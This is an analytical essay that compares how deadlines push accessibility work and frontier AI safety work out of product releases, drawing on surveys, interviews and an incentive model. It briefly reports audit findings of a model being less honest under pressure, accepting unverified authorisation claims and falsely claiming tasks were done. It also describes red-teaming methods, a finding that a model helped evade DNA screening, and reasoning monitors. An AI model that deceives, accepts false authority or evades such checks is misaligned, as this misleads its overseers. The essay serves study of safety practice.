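# Accessibility Under Deadlines as a Precedent for How AI Developers Trade Safety Work Against Release Schedules

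## What are accessibility work and AI safety work, and why compare them?

Digital accessibility means making websites, apps and other software usable by people with disabilities. AI safety, at the companies that train large AI models, means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves, and putting limits on it. Technology companies employ specialists in both fields, who work on products that their colleagues want to release by a certain date.

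Accessibility work has a longer history than AI safety work. The first edition of the main guidelines for accessible web pages dates from 1999, and *Skill, Will, or Both?* (Parthasarathy, Adler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 160 accessibility professionals about how their employers rank the work. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have only a few years of comparable history. If the two kinds of work are alike in the ways that matter, the record of accessibility work may help to explain or predict that of AI safety work.

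### Accessibility work: a checkout form

On the checkout page of an online shop, a sighted customer sees "Card number" above an empty box, clicks on the box and types. A blind customer may use a screen reader, a program that reads the contents of a page aloud, and move between fields with the keyboard. For this to work, the page's code has to connect the words "Card number" to the box below them. If the developer has only placed the words nearby, the screen reader may announce an unnamed text field, and the customer has to guess which of eight boxes is for the card. Many forms mark a field that was filled in incorrectly by turning its border red. A customer who can't see the border presses "Pay", nothing happens, and they press it again. The "Pay" button may also be just a coloured rectangle that responds to a mouse click but that the Tab key skips.

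The repairs are mostly small. The developer labels each box in the code, writes the error in words that the screen reader will announce, and replaces the rectangle with a real button. Accessibility work is all the designing, building, testing and repairing of this kind. Besides blindness, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, counts disabilities of hearing, movement, speech and cognition. Its *Introduction to Web Accessibility* gives the examples of a transcript for someone who can't hear a recording and keyboard access for someone whose hands can't control a mouse.

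Most accessibility laws and audits refer to a technical standard called the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or WCAG. W3C has updated it several times since 1999, and the current version, 2.2, is also an ISO standard. Montclair State University summarises its aim as a single shared standard that serves individuals, organisations and governments internationally. WCAG consists of testable requirements, which W3C sorts into three levels of strictness. For instance, a user must be able to operate the page from a keyboard, and a form that detects an error must describe it in text.

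Software can check part of a site's accessibility. It can quickly find an image with no text description, but it can't reliably tell whether a description fits the picture. W3C states that no tool alone can determine whether a site meets the accessibility guidelines. A knowledgeable person also has to test the site, for example by trying to buy something through its order form.

That somebody is often a specialist, though the specialist seldom builds the form. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe how designers plan an accessible product, engineers write compliant code and fix the faults found in testing, and managers decide who gets hired and how much time and money the work gets. Most of these people don't learn the necessary skills in university computing courses, so companies bring in dedicated experts to train the teams, oversee design and development, and report on how far a product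 conforms to accessibility standards.

The advice to start accessibility work early goes back to at least 2005 and has changed little since. Practitioners call this "shift left", meaning that the work moves from the end of development to the beginning. Starting early avoids rework. A developer can add a label in a minute while writing the form, but adding it after launch means reopening finished code and testing the payment process again. The opposite is deferral, which means releasing a product with known work undone on the understanding that someone will do it later. Some companies guard against deferral with a release gate, a check that a product must pass before release. In accessibility, the typical gate is a mandatory review by a skilled professional.

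### AI safety work: a model release

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, went to vetted people and organisations. Ten weeks later Anthropic released version 5.2 in the same way, so the steps below recur several times a year.

Some AI safety work tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes how biologists and chemists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then scored that help from 0, no better than a textbook, to 4, the level of a world-leading expert. For much of this they used a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what a model knows. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved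 an expert meaningful time. On an automated test of practical virology, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones.

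Adversarial testing, or red teaming, measures how easily someone can get past the model's refusals. A prompt that does so is called a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a rival model that same September, describes automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, the model would survive a hundred attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A short round of testing can therefore make a model look much more secure than it would be against a patient attacker.

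Developers have to fix the problems that testers find. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is an outside tester, meaning an organisation other than the developer that examines a model. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early version of that OpenAI model refused only 2.1% of such requests when its separate biology filters were switched off. With all safeguards on, the early version refused every request, so the fault lay in one of several layers. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI still had to supply an updated version, which refused all such requests when retested.

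Alignment training shapes how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. After the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, Anthropic trains it further to act on the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and then audits the result. The audit of Mythos 5.1 found that it was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than one of them, Claude Opus 5.

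The main safeguards around the model are classifiers, smaller programs that screen conversations as they happen and block those that touch on subjects such as weapons. Anthropic also controls who can get an exemption, rewards outsiders who report weaknesses, and protects the model from theft. OpenAI also runs a monitoring system on Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop it automatically. The system runs whenever a customer's Astra model uses tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost".

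AI safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, training it to behave as intended, and building safeguards, monitoring and security around it. The developer reports on this work in a system card (some companies call it a model card), which it publishes with the model. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models is more than 200 pages long.

The rules for deciding whether the results are good enough come from a safety framework, a developer's published statement of which risks it tests for and which safeguards it requires before going on. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Such frameworks have since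 served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met this threshold, which meant stronger safeguards both during development and before release. The company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release to go ahead. Earlier in the process, Astra also had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Unlike a shop's half-finished checkout form, a model that can break into computer systems might cause harm while it is still being developed.

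The two kinds of gate differ in who sets the standard. W3C, not the shop, writes the requirements for the checkout form, whereas a frontier developer writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, complained after reading the one for version 5.2 that such assessments are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and the company then judges whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, adds that the decisions are usually good, but disputes one of them and asks what number would have changed another. WCAG also leaves room for judgement, such as whether a description fits its picture, but much less.

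### What the two have in common

Both kinds of work depend on a minority of specialists who can find a problem more easily than they can fix it. The accessibility reviewer who can't get past the card field needs an engineer to change the form. SecureBio could show that the refusals were weak, but only OpenAI could retrain the model. At AI developers, the division between specialists and the people who build the model is less clear. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the choice of training data to the grading of the model's answers, and much of that is routine work for the people who build the model.

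Accessibility and safety differ from features such as one-click payment or better coding. An online shop can take money from most of its customers through a form that a blind person can't use. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the extra safeguards on Fable add nothing to the abilities that Anthropic advertises. There are exceptions in both fields. Accessible pages are easier to use on a phone or in bright sunlight, and a customer will notice when a model falsely reports that it has finished a task.

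Most customers, though, never notice accessibility or safety work. A sighted shopper can't see whether a form field is labelled for screen readers, and someone who uses a model to draft letters will probably never set off a biology classifier. Users notice safeguards mainly when they misfire. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to block some harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it wanted.

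When accessibility or safety work is missing, the harm falls largely on people outside the firm. A blind customer can't complete a purchase, while the shop sees one more abandoned basket among thousands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders bear the consequences of AI systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. The comparison is imperfect, because the blind shopper was trying to be a customer, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. This difference affects what each firm stands to lose, and so its incentives.

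The comparison with accessibility concerns safety work that competes with a release, such as the tests, repairs and safeguards that developers must finish before launch or leave unfinished. Much other AI safety work falls outside it. Researchers also study how models work internally and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and these projects can span several generations of models. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap for longer-term goals, and in April 2026 it announced that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects planned there. Such research can lose staff or computing power to product teams, but it isn't tied to a launch date.

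### Three meanings of "precedent"

Calling accessibility a precedent for AI safety (in the everyday sense, not the legal one) could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The comparison could be a claim about mechanism, namely that deadlines lead AI developers to skip safety tests through the same steps that lead companies to skip accessibility repairs to a checkout form. Testing this claim requires evidence about how decisions were made, such as who knew the work was unfinished and who had the authority to delay the release. Finding that both kinds of work sometimes go undone would not be enough, since that can happen for many reasons, including lack of skill.

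Claiming that AI safety will end up like accessibility is bolder than claiming that the two share a mechanism. More than 25 years after the first WCAG, most web pages still don't meet the guidelines well, but a shared mechanism doesn't imply that AI safety will also stay permanently behind. The same pressure can lead to different outcomes in two industries if one has more to fear from a failure or if regulators step in sooner.

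The claim about remedies is that whatever has raised the priority of accessibility, whether early involvement, mandatory review or the threat of a lawsuit, would do the same for safety. AI governance already borrows remedies from other fields. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine frontier developers using confidential information, and they draw on the example of financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. Their case doesn't require false accounts and unsafe models to have the same causes. Similarly, a review that works on checkout forms could work on AI models even if the two go wrong for different reasons. It could also fail on models because far fewer people know how to review them.

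## What priority do accessibility professionals say their employers give the work?

Accessibility can be a precedent for neglected safety work only if companies give it a low priority. Accessibility professionals, who are well placed to know, are split on whether they do. Of the 160 whom Parthasarathy and colleagues surveyed in 2024, just over half said that their leaders rank accessibility below other requirements or give it no priority, and just under half said that their leaders rank it equally or higher.

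The researchers, who work at universities in India and the United States, ran the survey online from mid-July to mid-December. They emailed 73 professionals they considered relevant, posted the link in a Slack community of 1,470 members, a WhatsApp group of 251 consultants and an X community of 723, and promoted it at conferences. Of the 165 people who responded, five had no accessibility role and went no further than the second question. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how much the groups overlap or how many conference-goers saw the link. But the three online groups had 2,444 memberships together, so most people who could have responded probably didn't.

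Nearly half of those who did answer had at least eight years' experience, and 57% were consultants or subject-matter experts. About 39% worked in North America, 29% in Europe and most of the rest in Asia. More than a quarter identified as disabled, and 56% worked for companies with over 1,000 employees. Respondents with this background can tell whether a checkout form went live with its labels missing, but they have to infer what their managers thought about it.

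### How leaders rank accessibility

Respondents reported how much priority they thought engineering managers and upper management gave accessibility compared with other requirements. These included functional requirements (what the product does, such as taking a payment) and non-functional ones (such as speed and security). Of the 160 respondents, 47% said accessibility had lower priority than the other requirements, 5% said it had none, 42% said it had equal priority and 6% said it had higher priority.

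A sample of 160 is too small to establish that a majority of employers rank the work low. In a random sample of this size, the 52% who answered "lower" or "none" would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 160), or about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 60%. The sample also wasn't random, since people chose whether to take part, and this adds an error that no formula can estimate.

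That error could run in either direction. Specialists whose advice is repeatedly ignored have a good reason to fill in a survey about it. But everyone in the sample had held an accessibility job, so the survey largely misses companies that never created one. Parthasarathy and colleagues cite a study of over 3,000 software professionals in which about 77% said their workplace employed a dedicated accessibility professional. The other workplaces presumably don't give accessibility a higher priority.

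The favourable answers are also hard to interpret. The 6% who reported higher priority were nine people, eight of them at service companies that sell to other businesses. Some of those companies may be consultancies that sell accessibility work, though the paper doesn't specify. "Equal priority" is even less clear. It could mean that an unlabelled card field delays a release just as a broken payment button would, or only that both faults go into the same queue.

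Respondents were much more positive about their employers' principles. Three quarters said the organisation's values and mission aligned with accessibility goals, including 21% who called the alignment strong. Since 52% reported that accessibility had low or no priority, at least 27% must have reported both. Those employers already accept the case for accessibility, at least in principle, so more arguments for inclusion are unlikely to change much.

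A larger survey had somewhat more favorable results. The British charity AbilityNet surveyed 507 people between July and September 2025 for its *Attitudes to Digital Accessibility 2025* (2025). Accessibility was central to the jobs of 54% of them and part of the job for another 38%. When asked about their leaders, 38% said that accessibility was a high or very high priority, and 32% said that it was neither high nor low. If "neither high nor low" means roughly the same as "equal" in the smaller survey, then at most 30% called it a low priority, well below the smaller survey's 52%.

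Yet when AbilityNet asked about significant barriers to delivering accessibility, the most common answer, at 53%, was that "other priorities are seen as more important". The two results are compatible, because a task of middling priority gets done only if there is time left after more important work.

### Is the problem a lack of time?

Parthasarathy and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible barriers and let them tick as many as they liked. These were the most common choices:

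| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | 68.75% |
| Inadequate prioritisation, leading to a lack of time | 66.87% |
| A belief that accessibility brings little return on investment | 55.62% |
| Unwillingness, even when resources are on offer | 53.12% |
| Difficulty in getting teams to start early ("shift left") | 48.12% |
| Shortage of skilled people | 47.5% |
| Budget | 46.25% |

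The second row doesn't establish that two thirds of accessibility professionals lack enough time. The researchers asked for the major barriers "in your opinion", without limiting the question to the respondent's own employer, so a consultant could have answered from experience with several clients or from colleagues' complaints. The option also combined two ideas, with the lack of time in brackets as a result of the low priority. Someone who thought the priority too low but had never run short of time would have ticked the same box.

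Unwillingness is a more serious barrier than lack of time, because a longer schedule won't help if a team won't do the work even when someone offers the resources. At least a fifth of respondents must have chosen both barriers, since the two shares add up to 120%. Almost as many people blamed a shortage of skills as blamed a lack of will, so the answer to the question in the paper's title, *Skill, Will, or Both?*, is "both".

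The figures 68.75%, 53.12% and 47.5% appear again, in the same order, as the top three answers to a separate question about obstacles to starting early. This may be coincidence, since each corresponds to a whole number of people out of 160 (110, 85 and 76). It may also be a copying error, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 53%.

Level Access, which sells accessibility software, training and consulting, also asked about obstacles in its *State of Digital Accessibility Report* (2025). Of all respondents, 35% put competing priorities among the top three challenges for their accessibility programme, and 32% put insufficient time there. No other challenge ranked higher. The company's *How Development Leaders Are Accelerating Accessibility in 2026* separately reports the answers of engineering professionals, the people who would have to fix the form, and 42% of them put insufficient time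 in the top three. Engineering departments supplied only 7.6% of the full sample, or about 123 people, so their figure is less precise than the overall one.

These percentages are much lower than those in the table above, but limiting respondents to three challenges could explain much of the gap. The percentages for the seven barriers in the table add up to 386%, so the average respondent ticked nearly four. The rankings are more useful to compare. Competing priorities came first for AbilityNet and Level Access, and inadequate prioritisation came a close second to lack of awareness in the survey of 160. Three groups that differ in seniority and occupation ranked much the same complaint at or near the top, and that agreement is better evidence than any single percentage.

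None of this shows that deadlines are to blame. Nobody asked respondents whether a particular release had shipped with known accessibility faults, who had decided to go ahead, or whether a later date would have made a difference. In the answers that Parthasarathy and colleagues collected, speed comes up directly only in extra remarks some respondents added about why it is hard to start early. These remarks mention "pressure for faster output", but the paper doesn't give a count. To learn how a schedule displaces accessibility work, researchers have to interview the people involved, as some have done.

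### When the work starts and whether anyone checks it

Respondents can answer questions about a company's process more easily than questions about its leaders' priorities, because they can see whether a review takes place. Parthasarathy and colleagues report that 58% of respondents' organisations left accessibility until the later stages of engineering and testing, 31.5% began at the design stage, and only 10.5% began earlier, with user research.

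The 58% may describe only 77 of the 160 respondents, those with a mandatory accessibility review. The only question about stages in the questionnaire that accompanies the paper is about the timing of that review, and respondents without a mandatory review were told to skip it. If the figure comes from that question, it leaves out people who work for the less careful employers.

Respondents to Level Access's survey reported earlier starts. Of these, 28% said that work on accessibility began in planning, 27.5% in design, 24% in development, 13% in testing and 5% after launch. The share that waited until testing had risen from 8% a year before, while the share that began in design had fallen from 32%. Level Access doubts some of the early starts because only 28% of respondents reported using accessibility tools made for designers. It suggests that many teams talk about accessibility early without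 acting on it. That could well be true, but Level Access sells design tools of this kind, and a designer can choose readable colours and write a clear label without them.

Of the 160 professionals, 48.1% said that their organisation had a mandatory accessibility review. The survey asked only whether accessibility professionals carried out such a review, which respondents could place in user research, design, development or testing. A company that reviewed every design but never checked the finished product would therefore have counted, although Parthasarathy and colleagues' results table describes these as reviews "before product release". The survey also didn't ask whether the reviewer could stop a release. The share of these employers that require a product to pass an accessibility review before release is therefore likely to be below 48%, perhaps far below.

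Few employers measure the work. Only 25.6% of respondents reported established metrics, and that question was about how well accessibility professionals and engineers work together, not how accessible the products are. When AbilityNet asked about performance indicators for accessibility itself, 22% said they had them, 56% said they didn't and the rest weren't sure. Without such indicators, an engineering manager can easily see that a feature is late but has to investigate to learn that it can't be used with a keyboard.

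Specialists' advice often has little effect. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that 10% of respondents said designers and engineers always adopted their advice, while 28% said often, 51% occasionally and 11% rarely. Isolation can't be the only reason, since 60% said they collaborated with designers and engineers frequently or very frequently. At least 22% of the sample must have collaborated this often and still seen their advice adopted only occasionally or rarely.

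Here too the specialists were judging whether their own recommendations were followed, and an engineer might remember it differently. The answers also don't distinguish advice about serious faults from advice about minor ones. A team might be rated "occasionally" whether it fixed every fault that stopped a blind customer from paying and ignored forty minor ones, or did the reverse.

### Why executives report a brighter picture

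Elsewhere in its survey, Level Access reports that 77% of respondents' organisations have an accessibility policy, a person or team accountable for it and a dedicated budget, and that 62% have executives who are "highly supportive". These results are more favourable than those of the other two surveys, and most of the difference probably comes from who answered.

| | Parthasarathy and colleagues | AbilityNet | Level Access |
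|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July–December 2024 | July–September 2025 | July–August 2025 |
| Respondents | 160 | 507 | 1,622 |
| Link to accessibility | All have held an accessibility role | Central to the job for 54% | 4.4% work in an accessibility department |
| Seniority | 8.8% are accessibility managers | 47% hold non-managerial roles | 81% are in senior management or above |
| View of leadership | 52% report lower or no priority | 38% report high or very high priority | 62% report highly supportive executives |

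Level Access commissioned the market research firm Vanson Bourne to survey people involved in creating or planning digital products, mostly at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Four times as many respondents worked in legal departments as in accessibility departments. 42% held top-level posts, from director up to the board, so many of the people who rated executive support were executives themselves.

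AbilityNet asked people at every level the same question, and their answers varied widely with seniority. Among executives, 94% said that accessibility was a high or very high priority for leadership, compared with 54% of senior leaders, 32% of managers and 31% of staff with no managerial role. The sample included only about thirty executives and board members, so the 94% is imprecise, but the 63-point gap between executives and non-managerial staff is far too wide to be due to chance.

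If AbilityNet's respondents had the same mix of seniority as Level Access's, 42% would be at the top, 39% one step down and 19% below that. Applying AbilityNet's own figures of 94%, 54% and 31% to those groups gives a rough estimate of 66% who see accessibility as a high priority, instead of 38%. That is close to the 62% of Level Access's respondents who called their executives highly supportive. The match is partly coincidence, since the questions differ and Level Access counts directors as top-level management, but seniority alone could account for nearly all of the gap.

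The executives may still be right. An executive who has approved a policy and funded a team has given accessibility some priority, but may not hear when an engineer postpones adding a label. The specialist hears about the label, but may not know what the executive turned down to fund the team. None of these surveys matched senior and junior staff at the same employer, so the executives who responded may also work at unusually committed companies. But specialists are better placed to report what happens to the work shortly before a release.

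The surveys also measured different things. Having a policy, an accountable person or a budget is little evidence of which task an employer puts first when two compete for the same week. The budget figures are especially far apart, and they cover different kinds of spending. In Level Access's survey, 85% of respondents reported a dedicated budget for accessibility in general, while 15% of Parthasarathy and colleagues' respondents reported one for training engineers, designers and others. When AbilityNet asked about training budgets, 13% of respondents reported having one.

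Brian Grellmann, who leads accessibility research at the insurer Aviva, comments in AbilityNet's report that respondents in financial services were more likely than others to have defined roles and documented policies, yet none believed that their leaders saw accessibility as a high priority. His fairly hopeful explanation is that leaders may have set the priority some time ago and then handed the work over to become routine. That is plausible, but it would also mean that nobody senior is checking whether the work still gets done.

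Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Level Access benefits if readers believe that accessibility pays, and it reports that 75.5% of respondents saw an improvement in revenue. It also benefits if readers believe that their current process is inadequate, and it recommends its own developer tools alongside the finding that engineers lack time. AbilityNet is a charity, but it sells audits, consultancy and training, and it concludes that organisations need more training. Both organisations' advice deserves more suspicion than their counts. An outside firm ran Level Access's survey, and the company published the breakdown by department and seniority that makes the bias visible. The academics have nothing comparable to sell, but they are also advocates and describe accessibility as an essential requirement of all software.

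In Level Access's survey, 92% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their main website or other digital product was accessible. Yet in 2024, an automated scan by the accessibility group WebAIM found faults on about 96% of the home pages of the top million websites, according to figures that Parthasarathy and colleagues cite. Large organisations may do better than the average site, and a page with one detectable fault may still be usable, but these explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole discrepancy.

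### Has the priority changed over time?

The complaint about time is at least two decades old. Parthasarathy and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Jonathan Lazar and colleagues, in which many webmasters favored accessibility in principle but lacked the time, training and support from managers to achieve it.

Later surveys of varying reliability report similar findings. Bi, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility in Software Practice*, interviewed 15 practitioners at Microsoft and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Hengtian. They turned the interviews into 44 statements and asked 365 software practitioners in 26 countries to rate their agreement from 1 to 5. The statement that accessibility design lacks financial and organisational support scored 4.02, and the statement that accessibility is not a core requirement scored 4.00.

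The two complaints scored no more than average for the survey. All 44 statements scored between 3.38 and 4.27, including the claim that most commercial and mature projects follow accessibility design principles, which got 4.13. Respondents seem to have agreed with nearly everything put to them, so the two scores are weak evidence of firm agreement. The sample is also further from accessibility work, as only 108 of the 365 respondents had direct experience of it. Bi and colleagues' survey is more useful for showing that the complaint is made well beyond Europe and North America, since nearly half of the respondents lived in China.

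In January 2021, WebAIM surveyed 758 people who work on web accessibility. In its *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results*, 50% called their organisation very supportive of their efforts and 40% called it somewhat supportive. But 47% said their organisation's web products were not highly accessible, up from 37% in 2018. WebAIM attributes part of that increase to a larger share of respondents from corporations, whose websites tend to have more faults. The high figures for support don't mean that accessibility ranked higher in 2021 than in 2024, because a manager can support the work and still schedule it last.

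Surveys that repeated a question from one year to the next show only small changes. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of AbilityNet's respondents who saw accessibility as a leadership priority rose from 33% to 38%, and the share of Level Access's respondents who said their executives were highly supportive rose from 59% to 62%. Different people answered each year, so neither increase is strong evidence of a trend by itself.

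AbilityNet also found that the main barrier had changed from a lack of internal skills or experience in 2024 to competing priorities in 2025. The share of respondents citing skills or experience fell from 55% to 45%. But the 2025 survey added a new option, lack of knowledge about delivering accessibility, which half of respondents chose. Some of them might otherwise have chosen skills, so the change isn't clear evidence that companies had learned how to do the work and still weren't choosing to do it.

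AI may now be making the shortage of time worse. Level Access (2026) announced in September that AI was speeding up building digital products far more than testing them. In *AI Sped Up The Build*, Chung (2026) argues that the web may be getting less accessible as a result. He is Level Access's chief product officer, so the commercial caution applies here too. But one of AbilityNet's respondents reported in 2025 that their employer was using AI to replace staff, including part of the team that repaired accessibility faults, and no longer had a person checking the captions and image descriptions that the AI wrote. More than 500 people have since completed AbilityNet's *2026 Digital Accessibility Benchmarking Survey* (2026), with results due in December.

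## How does a deadline push accessibility or safety work out of a release?

A team can drop accessibility or safety work from a release without anyone deciding that the work doesn't matter. Managers set a launch date, the features take longer than planned, and the specialists first see the product when little time remains. Fixing the faults they find would delay the launch, so the team launches and plans to fix them later. If nothing visibly goes wrong, the team finds it easier to make the same choice next time.

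Researchers have interviewed people about these steps, but none of the studies below followed one release through all of them, so the sequence is pieced together from many people's accounts of different products. Most interviewees on the AI side were responsible-AI staff, who deal with problems such as bias, privacy and offensive output in social media, business software and similar products. None of the studies set out to interview the people who test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons or break into computer systems.

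Responsible-AI staff can describe how technology companies treat specialists who might delay a launch, and frontier developers are technology companies too. But many responsible-AI reviewers have no formal power over a release, whereas a safety framework requires certain tests before release, at least on paper. Deadline pressure might therefore affect frontier testing less, or it might become pressure to change the framework.

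### The date comes first

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees said that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and control how they spend their time, then had to meet those dates. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Sam, found the product teams friendly enough, but they would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

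*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 26 AI ethics staff from eight companies. One company had brought in an applied scientist to reduce the possible harms of an important new product. The scientist had three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these hadn't made the date negotiable. Another participant said that product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, which makes it hard to plan a fix that takes months.

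A fixed schedule can also rule out research with disabled people. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at one large company, where the researchers also worked. One interviewee had wanted to study how people with assistive technology used the company's internal IT support. The study never took place because the company's approval process, meant to protect participants, took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities by the time it ended.

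Product managers may have less freedom to move a date than their colleagues think, and may not feel able to give a specialist another week. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. The interviewees mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set, rather than as people who could stop a product on ethical grounds. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked the product.

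### What an overrun does to the remaining work

Suppose 100 working hours remain before the online shop launches its new checkout page. The team has planned 80 hours for features and 20 for accessibility. The features overrun by 15% and take 92 hours. That leaves 8 hours for accessibility, 60% less than planned.

A modest overrun does this much damage because a large task takes its extra time from a small one. If *F* is the number of hours planned for features, *A* the number planned for accessibility and *v* the feature overrun as a fraction of *F*, then the share of accessibility time lost is *v* × *F* / *A*. Here that is 0.15 × 80 / 20 = 0.6. An overrun of 25% would use up all the accessibility time. If the team had planned 90 hours for features and 10 for accessibility, an overrun of about 11% would have been enough.

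The shortage of time explains only a small part of the loss. The two tasks now need 112 hours, and the team has 100. If the team cut both in proportion, each would get about 89% of the time it needed, and accessibility would lose about 2 hours instead of 12. Launching 12 working hours late would leave time for all the accessibility work. Accessibility loses 60% of the time it needs because the team finishes the features first and gives accessibility whatever is left.

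These numbers are only an illustration, since none of the interviewers recorded hours, but several interviewees described the same order of priority. One participant in Moharana and colleagues' study helped product teams plan tests for stereotypes in a model's output and would suggest checking for disability as well as gender and race. The teams usually ignored the suggestion or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done when it strongly conflicted with product goals and there was no near-term legal risk.

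### Why the features come first

Companies reward their staff for features, which are easy to count. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. In the model, rewarding the easily measured tasks is enough to draw effort away from the others, even when the worker cares about them. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, gives them less reason to encourage curiosity.

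Applied to an engineer who builds features and also makes them accessible, the pay equation is:

*w* = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂

Here *w* is total pay, *β* is a fixed salary, *x*₁ is the measured output of features and *x*₂ is the measured output of accessibility work. The rewards per unit of measured output are *α*₁ and *α*₂. Each measure equals the engineer's real effort plus a random error. If the error in *x*₂ is so large that the measure is useless, paying for it would reward only luck, so the employer sets *α*₂ to zero.

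Effort is also a burden on the engineer, who gets tired and loses time. The important assumption is that the tasks compete, so each hour spent on features makes the next hour of accessibility work more of a burden. The engineer keeps adding hours to each task until the burden of one more hour would equal the reward for it.

For example, suppose an engineer spends *t*₁ hours on features and *t*₂ hours on accessibility. The burden of one more hour is *t*₁ + ½*t*₂ for features and *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ for accessibility. The engineer receives a reward of 15 an hour for features and none for accessibility, but believes in accessibility and gets satisfaction worth 15 an hour from it. The engineer will then spend 10 hours on each, because at that point the burden of one more hour of either is 10 + 5 = 15, matching the benefit.

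Now the employer doubles the reward for features to 30. The engineer switches to spending 30 hours on features and none on accessibility. The effort of another hour on features would be 30, equal to the reward, and the effort of even the first hour on accessibility would be 15, equal to the satisfaction it would bring. The engineer cares about accessibility as much as before. But the output of features has tripled, so a manager who looks only at the measured task will think the new reward is a great success.

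Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be when the employer can't measure the other one:

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more hour of each task is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the engineer does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much each task adds to the burden of the other. The bottom of the fraction lowers the reward if the engineer dislikes risk (*r*) or the measure of features is noisy (*σ*₁²). The top, which is more relevant here, is the value of an hour of features minus the value of the accessibility work it displaces. In the example above, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is ½, so each hour of features displaces half an hour of accessibility. If an hour of accessibility is worth twice as much to the employer as an hour of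 features, the best reward for features is zero, and the employer should pay only a salary.

The model implies several remedies. The employer can weaken the reward for features, or measure accessibility better and reward it too. It can also limit the competing activity, or divide the jobs so that people who do hard-to-measure work have no easily measured task to distract them.

Technology companies already divide the jobs when they hire specialists. This helps less than it could, because a specialist can find the unlabelled card field, but an engineer rewarded for features has to fix it. The remedies also assume that the employer values the neglected work highly. If an inaccessible form harms blind shoppers a lot but the shop very little, *B*₂ is small, and the employer's best choice in the model is a strong reward for features.

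The interviews support the model's account of rewards. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In their survey, though, only 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged teams by headline figures such as revenue or monthly users, so people who delayed a launch risked their promotions. One doctoral student interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he saw no such proof while he was there.

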